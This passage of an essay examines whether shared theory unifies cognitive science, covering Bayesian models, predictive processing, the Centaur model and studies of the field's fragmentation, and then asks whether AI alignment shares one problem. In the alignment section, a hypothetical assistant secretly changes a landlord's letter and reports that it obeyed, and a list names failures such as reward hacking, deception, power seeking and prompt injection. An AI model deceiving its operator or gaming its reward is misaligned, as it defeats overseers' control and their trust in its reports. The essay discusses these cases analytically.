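In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) complained that much Bayesian research tried to explain behaviour from rational principles, without reference to mental processes or the brain. They called this "Bayesian fundamentalism" and compared it to behaviourism, which had also set mechanisms aside. This was a serious accusation in a field that began as a revolt against behaviourism. They also argued that Bayes' rule only counts votes for each hypothesis, so the psychological content of a model lies in its hypotheses and priors. They wanted Bayesians to study these as claims about what people represent, and to connect them with what psychologists knew about memory and attention.

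Nick Chater, Tenenbaum, Griffiths and three others replied that Jones and Love had imagined Bayesian fundamentalism, and that Bayesians already cared about algorithms, representations and neural circuits. The comparison with behaviourism is inexact, because a strict behaviourist would not have attributed 5,083 hypotheses about numbers to anyone. It is fairer when applied to Bayesians who say that people only behave *as if* they weighed hypotheses, because that claim doesn't commit them to any view of what happens inside the head, not even the broad computational thesis.

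The following year Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, attacked the evidence for Bayesian models. They objected mainly that a modeller can choose the priors after seeing the data. For example, objects seem to move more slowly when visibility is poor, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this illusion by a prior belief that most things move slowly, which has more influence when the eyes supply less evidence. They admitted that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Later experiments showed that the illusion can reverse at higher speeds, so that poorly visible objects seem to move faster than they do. Simoncelli and a colleague replied that a prior that rises again at high speeds could also fit such a result.

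A modeller can also adjust the goals that a model assumes people have. Professional goalkeepers usually dive before a penalty taker kicks the ball, although they would save more shots if they waited. One group of researchers argued that this is rational if goalkeepers also care about seeming to try. The explanation is plausible, but if goalkeepers waited, a modeller could call that rational too, by assuming that they care only about saving shots.

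Bowers and Davis also doubted that people are good at Bayesian reasoning. Suppose 5 men in every 1,000 have a certain cancer, and a blood test detects 99.5 per cent of cases but also gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy men. Of 1,000 men, about 5 will correctly test positive and about 10 will falsely test positive, so a man who tests positive has only about a one in three chance of having the cancer. In a 1982 study, 95 of 100 doctors given a similar problem gave an answer close to the test's detection rate, as if the rarity of the disease made no difference.

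Griffiths and colleagues replied that they rarely set out to show that people are optimal. They compare behaviour with the best solution to a problem to find out which problem people are solving. Nobody could compute the best solution exactly in most real cases. A person has about a thousand kinds of smell receptor, for example, and the full calculation for an arbitrary pattern of activity among them is unmanageable. On flexibility, they distinguished a *model*, which an experiment can refute, from a *framework*, which scientists judge by whether it keeps generating useful models. Connectionism is also a framework in this sense, and its modellers are free to choose the network, the learning method and the training examples. Critics attacked McClelland and Rumelhart's past-tense model for its choice of training examples.

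The reply about flexibility is fair, but a particular model is still open to criticism if someone chose its priors to fit the data. The best answer is to measure priors independently. In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a 39-year-old man would live, or how much a film would earn in total given its takings so far. They took the priors from real records of lifespans and box-office takings, and people's typical answers were mostly close to the Bayesian ones. Researchers may still tend to report the tasks on which people do well. Marcus and Davis (2013) make this criticism in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, and add that modellers have also been selective about which version of a model they apply to each task.

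In their reply to Griffiths and his colleagues, Bowers and Davis asked what the Bayesians now claimed. Bayesian articles had titles such as "Motion illusions as optimal percepts", and prominent Bayesians had written that the brain probably carries out Bayesian computations. If these researchers meant only to describe the problems that people solve, their claim was far less exciting than it had sounded.

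The two readings of the approach would also unite researchers to different degrees. Almost anyone can accept that Bayes' rule is a useful standard of comparison, but a neuroscientist who accepts it need not change her research. The claim that the brain stores probabilities and combines them by Bayes' rule would give neuroscientists and psychologists something definite to test together, though many of them would reject it. Around 2011 even sympathetic reviewers said there was little experimental support for any theory of how neurons represent uncertainty. Griffiths and colleagues found more encouragement in newer results, such as evidence that neurons give more weight to the more reliable of two senses.

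### Predictive processing and the free-energy principle

The theory of *predictive processing* makes a bolder claim about the brain. Its supporters hold that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, and that the signals it sends from the senses to higher levels are mainly *prediction error*, the difference between what it expected and what it received. Suppose a woman expects her cup to be 10 centimetres to the right of her plate, but a glance suggests 14. If memory and sight are equally reliable, the estimate with the smallest total squared error is 12. If memory is three times as reliable, its squared error counts three times as much, and the best estimate is 11. Under common assumptions about noise, Bayes' rule gives the same answers. A brain could therefore approximate Bayesian inference just by reducing its errors.

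The computational neuroscientists Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave a well-known example in 1999. Some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short bar but weakly if the bar extends beyond the small area they cover. Rao and Ballard trained a predictive network on photographs of natural scenes, and some of its units behaved the same way. Lines in such scenes usually continue, so the network's higher levels could predict the middle of a long bar from its surroundings, which left these units little error to signal. The middle of a short bar was harder to predict, so the error was larger.

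The neuroscientist Karl Friston went further with the *free-energy principle*, which is meant to cover perception, action and ultimately all living things. Free energy here is a quantity from statistics:

F = D[q(s), p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The observation is o, its hidden cause is s, and q(s) is the organism's current estimate of that cause. D measures how far this estimate is from the one Bayes' rule would give, and is never negative. The term −ln p(o) measures how surprising the observation is, given the organism's expectations. An organism can reduce F by improving its estimate, which is perception, or by acting so that it observes something less surprising. For example, a man whose body "expects" to be at 37 °C can put on a coat when he is cold. Friston argues that anything that stays alive must behave as though it kept F low.

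In 2013 the philosopher Andy Clark wrote that this family of ideas offered the best clue yet to a unified science of mind and action. Critics asked why, if people act to minimise surprise, they don't sit in a dark, silent room, where hardly anything is surprising. Friston, Clark and a colleague replied that people don't expect to live in dark rooms, and that someone who stayed in one would soon be hungry, which would itself be surprising. The reply is reasonable, but it suggests that a theorist can accommodate any behaviour by crediting the organism with suitable expectations, such as a hermit's expectation of sitting in a dark room.

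Friston accepts much of this. In a 2018 interview, he said that the principle can't be falsified and likened it to Hamilton's principle in physics, from which physicists derive the equations of motion. But physicists have to specify the forces before they can use Hamilton's principle to predict a planet's path, and astronomers can then find that the prediction was wrong. The free-energy principle similarly needs specific models, such as Rao and Ballard's, to make testable predictions. The principle alone leaves neuroscientists and psychologists about as free to ignore each other as the cyberneticists were when they shared the term "feedback", but those models can give them a reason to check each other's results.

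### Centaur

Centaur, the newest candidate for a single model of cognition, is based on almost no theory. It is a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and a large group of colleagues adapted to predict what people do in psychology experiments, and they described it in *Nature* in July 2025.

The researchers first collected data from 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote it all out in plain English. One experiment might involve choosing between gambles, another remembering words, and another learning which of two slot machines pays better. Each transcript gave the instructions, then what the participant saw and chose on every trial. They named this collection Psych-101.

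They then *fine-tuned* Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, about 0.15 per cent as many. The model had to predict each choice from everything earlier in the transcript, and they adjusted the added weights only in response to errors in predicting choices.

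Binz and his colleagues first tested Centaur on participants it had not been trained on, about a tenth of those in each experiment. In almost every experiment, it predicted their choices better than both the original Llama and the models psychologists had designed for that kind of task. They then gave it a harder test, using experiments that differed from those in its training data. Centaur had been trained on a game about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and it also predicted choices in a version about magic carpets. It did well on a game with three options after training on games with two slot machines, and on a test of logical reasoning, a subject missing from its training data. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although the researchers had not used any scans in training.

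Critics soon questioned whether Centaur amounts to a model of cognition. Jeffrey Bowers, a critic of the Bayesians, and several colleagues tested its short-term memory and reported that it could recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven. A model can evidently predict people's choices without sharing their limitations.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding asked whether Centaur uses the instructions. In one test, they replaced the instructions in the transcripts with an order to always press the J key. A participant who understood this would press J every time, but Centaur often still predicted the choices from the original experiments better than the psychologists' models did. It could do this because past choices are often good predictors of the next one. Someone who has pressed the same key six times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the task is.

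In its main tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and received the participant's real choice before the next trial. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues instead ran it through whole sessions with its own earlier choices in place of a participant's, and found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Binz and his colleagues had run similar simulations on a few tasks and found a closer match, so Centaur may imitate people well in some experiments and poorly in others.

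These results weaken the inference from good prediction to a humanlike mechanism, though one network still predicts the next choice across an unusually wide range of experiments. That range includes only experiments that can be written out as text, and most of the participants came from Western, educated populations. Little in Psych-101 would help a linguist who studies grammar or an anthropologist who studies how a crew steers a ship.

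### Whether prediction could unite a field

If a successor to Centaur predicted every choice in every experiment, cognitive scientists could still disagree about why people choose as they do. A connectionist could point out that the model is a network that learned from examples. A classicist could look for variables and rules inside it, as Yukang Yang and colleagues did with other language models. A Bayesian could say that both the network and the people approximate the same calculation. All three could study the model without giving up their theories.

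Biology offers a precedent for cooperation in this situation. Every two years since 1994, research groups have competed to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 a neural network called AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin. It does not explain the steps by which a protein folds, but biologists in many specialties use its predictions, because drug designers and geneticists often need to know a protein's shape and can work from the shape alone. The competition was useful even before AlphaFold 2, because it gave groups with different methods a common test that none of them could tailor to its own theory.

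A collection like Psych-101 could provide the same kind of test for models of choice, and could settle some disputes about whether modellers pick tasks that suit their models. It is less clear who needs Centaur's predictions for other work. The most obvious users are psychologists who want to try out an experiment before recruiting participants. The criticisms of Centaur matter most to them because they would be relying on it in new situations.

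Binz and his colleagues suggested that Centaur could also help researchers improve simpler models. In one of the experiments, people chose between two products after seeing which ones several experts, some more reliable than others, recommended. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of the participants' strategy. In that description, people counted the recommendations and followed the most reliable expert only if there was a tie. The researchers turned this into a simple model and looked for choices that Centaur had predicted correctly but the simple model had not. In many of these, people had sided with the most reliable expert against the majority. The researchers then revised the simple model to weigh the number of recommendations against the most reliable expert's choice on every trial. The revised model predicted choices about as well as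 Centaur did and was still easy to understand.

Centaur's accuracy showed them that their explanation was incomplete and where to look for the missing part. If psychologists from different schools saw such omissions as failings in their own models, they would share the problem of predicting choices accurately, even without a shared theory. Researchers would first have to agree that predicting choices is one purpose of a theory of the mind. A linguist who studies competence, or a philosopher who thinks the mind's function is not to produce behavior such as key presses, has no obvious reason to agree.

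## Whether the theoretical disputes caused the fragmentation

The last premise of the shared-theory argument is that cognitive science fragmented because its researchers stopped agreeing about computation. They did stop agreeing about symbols and rules, although most still explained thought by mental representations and how people process them. But this doesn't show that the disciplines lost contact or, if they did, that the disagreement was the cause. The best-known attempt to find out what happened is *What happened to cognitive science?*, in which Núñez and five colleagues measured the state of the field.

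### Four measures of the field

Núñez and colleagues took two of their indicators from the journal *Cognitive Science* and two from universities:

1. They recorded the departments of the journal's authors since 2000. Psychologists heavily outnumbered everyone else.
2. They examined which journals *Cognitive Science* cited, and which cited it, in 2000, 2007 and 2014. Its closest connections were with psychology journals.
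3. They looked at who teaches in the few departments that grant doctorates in cognitive science. Most of the staff hold doctorates in one of the older disciplines, and the mix differs greatly between departments.
4. They compared the courses that 33 North American institutions require for a bachelor's degree in cognitive science. Only eight institutions devoted more than half of the required coursework explicitly to cognitive science, and seven required no such course at all. No single discipline was part of the core requirements at more than 80 per cent of them, and none required anthropology.

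"What happened to cognitive science?" (Núñez et al., 2019) concluded that psychology had largely absorbed the journal *Cognitive Science*, and that cognitive science had never grown from a collection of disciplines into a coherent field.

To explain this, they use Lakatos, who thought researchers in a successful programme protect its hard core with a belt of adjustable assumptions. In cognitive science, they say, various schools challenged the hard core from within and to some extent refuted it, and nobody built a robust belt around it. Their explanation is close to the third premise.

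They also suggest that other disciplines gradually lost interest in studying the mind in terms of computation and representation, and that cognitive psychologists came to dominate because their approach fits those assumptions best. For example, they quote the announcement of the society's 2017 meeting, which called for closer links between theories and "computational foundations". They doubt that this focus leaves much room for anthropologists or biologists.

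The way universities divide up staff can make a curriculum incoherent whatever cognitive scientists believe about computation, and this may be a simpler explanation than the theoretical disputes. Goldrick (2025), in *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*, describes a degree programme with no department of its own and the equivalent of half a teacher. Students need 14 courses to graduate, and only two of the required ones are specifically for them.

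### The replies

*Topics in Cognitive Science*, the society's second journal, published eleven commentaries on the article. Several critics agreed that psychology had become too dominant but denied that the field had failed.

Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, objects that Lakatos's test is the wrong one for a whole discipline. Newton's mechanics was a research programme, but physics is a discipline that has contained several, and a physicist who gives one up is still a physicist. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, points out that cognitive psychology might not count as a coherent discipline either. Psychologists have studied forgetting since the 1880s and still disagree about whether memories mainly decay or mainly interfere with one another.

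This objection undermines Núñez and colleagues' explanation but not their measurements. Psychologists could have crowded out the other disciplines even if the field never had a hard core.

Other critics questioned the measurements. Núñez and colleagues sorted journals into a tree, with each journal on a single branch. Schunn argues that this method suits a mixed field badly, because a journal with equally strong ties to psychology, linguistics and computer science does not belong on any one branch. He adds that, even in these trees, the core journals of cognitive science moved closer together between 2000 and 2014, and further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that psychology was absorbing them.

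*The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) shows how counting citations by journal can miss much of a discipline's contribution. A 2008 *Cognitive Science* article by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris examined how people in rural Madagascar think about death and ancestors. More than half of its 51 sources were anthropological, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals, partly because anthropologists often publish in books.

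Bender also examined *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which publishes themed collections of articles. Of its first 42 collections, 13 included anthropological work, whereas anthropologists were practically absent from the 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* that Núñez and colleagues had counted. But the editors of *Topics* deliberately look for neglected subjects, so its contents are better evidence of what editors can arrange than of whom cognitive scientists usually read.

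Some replies were more optimistic. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, say that the criteria misrepresent the field and that it is thriving in research and education. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* grants that the account of decline may be accurate, but holds that cognitive science is alive and has taken a path its founders did not anticipate. Even if both are right about the field's health, they have not shown that it is cohesive.

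Núñez and colleagues answered in 2020 that their argument depended on the difference between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work. In their view, cognitive science began as a multidisciplinary field and has stayed one. They repeated that the field has a marked imbalance between disciplines, no coherent conceptual core and no consistent curriculum.

This answer creates a problem for the third premise, because if cognitive science never became interdisciplinary, it had little cohesion to lose, and a dispute about computation could not have broken it up. The main exception was the partnership between psychologists and computer scientists, so a loss of cohesion is most likely to be found there.

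### Whether the disciplines lost contact

Most of the four indicators count the people or courses in each discipline. These counts are a poor measure of cohesion, because a journal written mostly by psychologists could still draw heavily on linguistics and computer science.

Schunn and colleagues measured this more directly in 1998 by comparing articles in *Cognitive Science* from 1977–81, 1984–88 and 1991–95. In each period, slightly fewer than half of the articles took at least a quarter of their references from each of two or more disciplines. Between the second and third periods, the share of articles that combined computer simulation with experimental data almost doubled. At the society's conferences in 1994 and 1995, about half of the papers with several authors had authors trained in different disciplines.

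By these measures, contact was steady or growing for at least the journal's first two decades. However, the researchers treated cognitive science itself as a discipline, so an article that cited only psychology journals and *Cognitive Science* could count as drawing on two disciplines. This might hide some decline in contact between the older disciplines.

However, Núñez and colleagues cite studies of citations which found that the journal became less interdisciplinary from the 2000s and began to rejoin cognitive psychology. So contact between disciplines probably declined, but much of the decline seems to have come after the mid-1990s.

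### What a split over theory would look like

If the disputes over computation caused the decline, researchers should have divided by theory as well as by discipline. The divisions should have appeared after the challenges to computation, and the disciplines most hostile to computation should have left the field first.

If the field had divided by theory, connectionist psychologists and connectionist computer scientists might have kept reading each other but stopped reading classicists. The four indicators could not detect this because they record people's disciplines, not their theories. Schunn suggests that theoretical schools form partnerships across disciplines. Psychologists who think that much of our knowledge is innate have more in common with linguists, while those who think we learn most of it have more in common with computer scientists. If he is right, theoretical disagreement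 partly determines which disciplines work together, and it can connect disciplines as well as divide them.

Linguistics offers a better test. Chomsky's followers were among the strongest supporters of symbols and rules, yet their leading journal seems to have ignored *Cognitive Science*. In the 1980s a rival school, cognitive linguistics, argued that language depends on general mental abilities rather than a special-purpose module. One of its founders, Ronald Langacker, published in *Cognitive Science* in 1986, as did Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner in 1998. If the third premise were true, we would expect the linguists closest to the field's original theory to take part more than their opponents, but this evidence, though it covers only a few articles, suggests the opposite.

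Some evidence supports the idea that the theoretical disputes caused the fragmentation. In the 1990s cognitive scientists argued about *situated cognition*, the view that thinking depends heavily on the situation. Schunn, Crowley and Okada report in *Interdisciplinarity Now and Then* that the society tended to favour the opposing view, which explained thinking in terms of symbols. They argue that people who can't agree on which questions are interesting or what data are acceptable are unlikely to share a journal.

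Their survey of authors at the 1995 conference also suggests that agreement helps collaboration across disciplines. Among collaborators from different disciplines, those who started with more similar ideas rated their projects as more successful (a correlation of 0.40), but similarity made no difference among collaborators from the same discipline. The survey covered only 56 papers and relied on the authors' own opinions. Collaborators may also have agreed about a particular problem, such as how children learn verbs, without agreeing about the nature of thought.

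The timing does not fit well with the idea that theoretical disputes caused the fragmentation. Computer science was the most cited discipline in the journal's first five years, but by 1984–88 citations to it had fallen by 40 per cent. Schunn and colleagues connect the fall with the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which gave computer scientists their own conference and journal in the early 1980s. The main connectionist volumes did not appear until 1986, so they can explain at most the end of the fall. Citations to computer science then recovered slightly, to just over a fifth of the total in 1991–95, although connectionists and classicists had been arguing for years by then.

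The decline from the 2000s fits the timing of the dynamical and embodied challenges better, since van Gelder published his argument about the governor in 1995. But the Bayesian approach was spreading quickly in the same years, and it gave psychologists new reasons to learn from computer scientists. The disputes may also have reduced contact a generation later, if professors who disagreed kept debating each other while their students read only one side. Testing this would require tracing what the students of each school went on to cite.

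The disciplines that Núñez and colleagues consider least compatible with computation had so little presence in the field that they could hardly have left it. Schunn, Crowley and Okada sampled the journal from 1977 to 2002 and found no first author from an anthropology department. Philosophers, linguists and neuroscientists each made up less than 5 per cent of first authors on average. The computational theory may have discouraged some of them from joining, but that would be a failure to attract people rather than a loss of existing members.

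Computer scientists did leave. They made up 41 per cent of first authors at the beginning. Gentner reports figures from Cooper in which artificial intelligence and computer science later fell from 25.3 to 11.6 per cent of submissions to the journal. These disciplines never rejected computation, though many of their members gave up symbols for neural networks.

Cooper's series starts in August 2002, so it doesn't cover the years when connectionism was new. It also can't be combined with the earlier figures into one trend, because it counts the fields that authors listed on submitted papers, while the earlier figures count the departments of published authors. Within the series, psychology's share also fell slightly, from 78.0 to 70.7 per cent, so psychologists were not simply replacing computer scientists. Linguistics rose from 21.3 to 25.2 per cent. The three shares add up to about 125 per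 cent at the start and 108 per cent at the end, because a paper could count under several fields. Papers that combined these three fields may therefore have become less common, unless authors were listing other fields instead.

Cooper also reports that the use of computational methods appears to be declining. If psychologists had come to dominate the field because they were the most committed to computation, we might have expected its use to increase.

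### Three other explanations

Artificial intelligence became more of an engineering subject. Programmers could judge a system by how well it worked, without asking whether people think the same way. When Schunn and colleagues sampled two leading artificial intelligence journals in the mid-1990s, they found no articles that reported studies of human behaviour. Gentner adds that many artificial intelligence researchers now work in industry, on projects that don't require them to think about the nature of cognition. This shift towards engineering explains why artificial intelligence would leave cognitive science even though its researchers still believed in computation, which the third premise cannot explain. The explanation is weakest for the early 1980s, where the link to the new association rests mostly on timing. Theory may also have played a part. Núñez and colleagues note that classical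 programs struggled with common sense and everyday language. Engineers may have lost interest in psychology partly because programs built on theories of human reasoning had disappointed them.

Neuroscience acquired its own methods and money. From the early 1990s, functional magnetic resonance imaging let researchers track changes in blood oxygen in the brains of healthy people during a task. The scanners were expensive, and medical research funders paid for much of the work. By the early 2000s the Society for Neuroscience's main conference attracted about 40,000 people, compared with about 500 for the Cognitive Science Society's. Researchers who combined psychology with neuroscience could publish in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, and in 1996 and 1997 no article in *Cognitive Science* relied mainly on brain scans or on patients with brain damage. This is a good explanation of why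 one link on the Sloan hexagon stayed weak within the society. It doesn't explain a loss of neuroscientists, because the society never had many, and Gentner thinks their contribution has since grown from very small to sizeable.

Psychology was also larger than some of the other disciplines. Bender notes that the American Psychological Association has over 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association 10,000, and that few anthropologists specialise in cognition. But size can't be the whole explanation. Neuroscience is enormous, and when Schunn, Crowley and Okada searched library databases for 1990–95, they found about as many conference papers in philosophy as in psychology, and over 25 per cent more in linguistics. Psychology was also large in 1977, when computer scientists wrote more of the journal than psychologists did. Size probably mattered more once psychologists had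 become the majority. Gentner says that reviewers recognise excellent work more easily in their own area and have tended to insist on experiments with human subjects. A linguist or programmer who gets such a review may send the next paper elsewhere, which leaves psychologists as an even larger majority of the reviewers.

Together, these explanations account for the measured changes better than the disputes over computation do. The disputes may still have influenced which researchers joined the field and which neighbouring disciplines they read. The computational theory also mattered to the partnership between psychologists and programmers, but that partnership seems to have weakened mainly because programmers found the theory less useful. Disagreement between the two groups about whether the theory was true seems to have contributed much less.

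### Whether having many theories is a failure

Núñez and colleagues count the lack of a coherent conceptual core as a failure in itself. *Explanatory pluralism* is the view that a subject may need several theories that will not merge into one. If this is true of the mind, a field with only one theory would leave something out.

*The possibility of a pluralist cognitive science* (Dale, 2008) argues that expecting a single framework for all of cognition is unrealistic because the subject is so varied. Dale would prefer researchers to look for ways to integrate the perspectives that have already explained something in their own areas. *Explanatory Pluralism in Cognitive Science*, which he wrote a year later with the philosophers Eric Dietrich and Anthony Chemero, argues that the debate over which framework is correct cannot be resolved, because no single framework is likely to account for every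 cognitive process. It proposes that researchers ask how the available theories work together. Chemero supports this view even though he rejects representations in his own work and might have been expected to want the computational theory abandoned.

Bender gives finger counting as an example of a subject that no single approach fully explains. A child who counts to seven on her fingers represents a number, uses her body to do it, and keeps track of the count on her hands instead of in memory. Bender also compares the older theories of cognition to Newton's laws, which still hold in everyday situations after relativity. But physicists can derive Newton's laws from relativity for speeds far below that of light, so they know where the older theory stops working. Nobody has a similar derivation that shows where representational explanations stop working and dynamical ones take over.

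Pluralists may also stop looking for a unified theory too early. A pluralist could have accepted separate mechanisms for rules and similarity as permanent, and never looked for the single calculation that Tenenbaum used to explain both. Researchers have to try connecting theories to find out whether a subject needs many of them, and the answer may differ between memory and motor control.

*Explanations in cognitive science* (2021), by the philosophers Marcin Miłkowski and Mateusz Hohol, distinguishes unification from integration. *Unification* means building one theory that covers all of cognition, as Allen Newell hoped to do with a single architecture and some supporters of predictive processing hope to do with a single principle. *Integration* means getting different disciplines, approaches or theories to work together. It can be temporary, or it can produce an interfield theory, such as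 the claim that genes are in chromosomes. A field can therefore be highly integrated without being unified. Núñez and colleagues show that cognitive science lacks unification, but cohesion depends on integration.

Fields can be integrated even without a joint model. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient, Henry Molaison, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no new memories of events. But the psychologist Brenda Milner found that he got better at tracing a star in a mirror over several days, although he didn't remember having done it before. Because of the operation and Milner's test, anyone who models memory now has to explain how a person can keep one kind of learning and lose another, even if the model contains no neurons. Nobody had to combine a model of the brain with a model of learning to establish this.

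Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019) recommend training students to master the methods of at least one discipline and learn enough about others to collaborate. The resulting theoretical language would be a pidgin, a rather crude mixture like the simplified languages in Galison's trading zones. Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, does not think the six disciplines need equal status. An unequal field can still be cohesive if its psychologists use findings from the other disciplines.

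The main objection to pluralism is that it can excuse a lack of contact between frameworks. If each framework covers its own area, a researcher who never reads work from the others can describe this as a division of labour. Pluralists who want integration would disagree, but a field can accept many theories without doing the work that integration requires. Gentner celebrates the field's many theories, but also wants reviewers to accept simulations without new experiments and review boards to include every discipline.

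*A Cognitive Reformation* similarly argues that psychology's dominance matters because mixing disciplines can generate new ideas, models and methods. The 1995 survey partly supports this. Authors in interdisciplinary teams were more likely than others to say that their colleagues often proposed alternative hypotheses (45 against 28 per cent) and to list challenging each other's ideas as a benefit (56 against 39 per cent). But they were no more likely to call their projects very successful, and a follow-up three years later found that they were no more likely to have published the work elsewhere.

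More criticism is still valuable when two theories describe the same person. An infant's gaze may suggest that she remembers the toy is under B, but she may then reach for A. If a pluralist left infants' reaching to the dynamicists and their looking to psychologists who study what infants know about objects, neither group would have to explain the mismatch.

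## Whether AI alignment has one shared problem

AI alignment can be an example of a field that holds together without a shared theory only if its researchers share a problem, not just a wish for AI to turn out well. But published definitions of alignment, and of the closely related field of AI safety, differ on what would count as a solution.

### Four definitions and a rent increase

Under one common definition, an aligned system does what its operators intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has a fund for alignment research. *The Alignment Project*, which introduces the fund, gives the goal as ensuring that powerful systems "reliably act as we intend them to". Other researchers want systems to act on human values, which may differ from what a particular operator wants. Some care mainly about catastrophe. In 2024, for example, David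 Dalrymple and colleagues described the AI safety problem as the threat that very advanced systems might pose to human survival, or to people's power over their own future. The broadest definition covers harm of any kind, including biased hiring decisions and leaks of private data.

Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant to write a letter persuading his tenants to accept a rent increase, without mentioning that they can challenge it at a tribunal. The assistant writes a polite, accurate letter that leaves out the tribunal. It has done what the landlord intended, but by the standard of human values it has arguably failed, because most people think tenants should know their rights. It has also caused harm if some tenants pay money they didn't owe. Someone who worries only about catastrophe would not be concerned about the letter.

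Now suppose the assistant quietly adds a paragraph about the tribunal and tells the landlord that it followed his instructions. The tenants are better off, but the assistant has ignored what its operator intended. Someone who worries about catastrophe should also be more alarmed than before, because people could lose control of a system that deceives its operators whenever it thinks it knows better. An open refusal would satisfy more of these researchers, but it would still not give the landlord what he wanted.

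Definitions in the research literature are often too vague to settle such cases. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers, most of them found by searching computer science publications up to November 2023. Some authors define value alignment as matching the quantity that an AI system maximises to the one its human partner cares about. One group defines it by which social norms a system should prefer. Others name a broad goal without saying how to reach it, or give no definition at all. The reviewers' screening favoured papers that tried to define the term, so definitions are probably rarer in the literature as a whole.

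McKinlay and colleagues propose defining value alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI agents express abstract values, apply them in varied situations and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. This definition fits the landlord and his tenants well. But because the process never ends, no one can ever say that it has succeeded, so researchers who adopt this definition still need a way to tell whether the process is going well.

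### From a cleaning robot to ten failures

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues got around most of these disagreements in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design, and they named five problems that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. They illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

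- *Negative side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess.
- *Reward hacking*: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- *Scalable oversight*: nobody has time to check everything it throws away, so it must learn from very little feedback that sweet wrappers are rubbish and a stray phone is not.
- *Safe exploration*: it should try out new ways to mop, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
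- *Robustness to distributional shift*: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper with turning philosophers' concerns about superintelligent machines into a technical research agenda. Researchers could study all five problems in simple simulations, so someone concerned about accidents as small as a broken vase and someone who feared human extinction could learn from the same experiment.

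A list from August 2026 is quite different. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten widely studied failures that a model in public use might plausibly show. The ten include sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in a document the model is reading). The others are power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

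Only reward hacking appears by name on both lists. The 2016 robot moved around a building and learned by trial and error, while most of the newer failures involve what a language model writes. Social bias and privacy, which were not among the original five, are long-standing subjects of research on AI ethics. Comparing the lists exaggerates the change, because Amodei and his colleagues were proposing new research, while Chen, Wen and Kirchner needed failures that public tests already measured. Still, because the list changes, researchers can't define the field just by pointing to its founding problems. The change isn't in itself a sign of trouble, since biology's problem agendas also gain and lose questions over time.

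### The definition people endorse and the one they act on

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that many safety researchers endorse one definition of their field and work by another. Most would probably agree that AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, a definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the *Safety Conception*. In practice, they say, people often treat research on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal, even though it clearly aims to reduce harm.

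Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence for narrower views of AI safety includes definitions that begin broadly and then narrow. The Wikipedia article on AI safety lists accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their research aims to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower view the *Catastrophic Conception*. They also describe an *Engineering Conception*, which defines AI safety as applying the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. That definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reason to seek power, which many people regard as central. Harding and Kirk-Giannini show by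 example that the narrower views exist, but they didn't count how many researchers hold them.

They think the Safety Conception is the best of the three. It lets people judge each project by how much harm it would prevent, and it draws attention to causes that different harms share. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained similar material. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers on toxic language should follow work on what happens inside neural networks.

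However, reducing harm from AI is a shared goal, like reducing deaths from malaria. One team could remove bias from a hiring program while another learned to detect deception, and neither result would have to affect the other team's work. The argument that harms have common causes is more promising. If hate speech and bomb instructions come from the same feature of training, researchers can test a method for preventing one on the other, and a failure there counts against the method. The Safety Conception would therefore describe a shared problem to the extent that harms have common causes, which researchers would have to establish case by case.

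It would also leave out part of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI, and about what justice requires for people AI has already harmed, are not naturally questions about reducing harm.

### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. In their account, safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that carry past injustice into data and software. Some ethics researchers complain that speculation about future catastrophes diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already harming. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity rarely specify what to change in a model.

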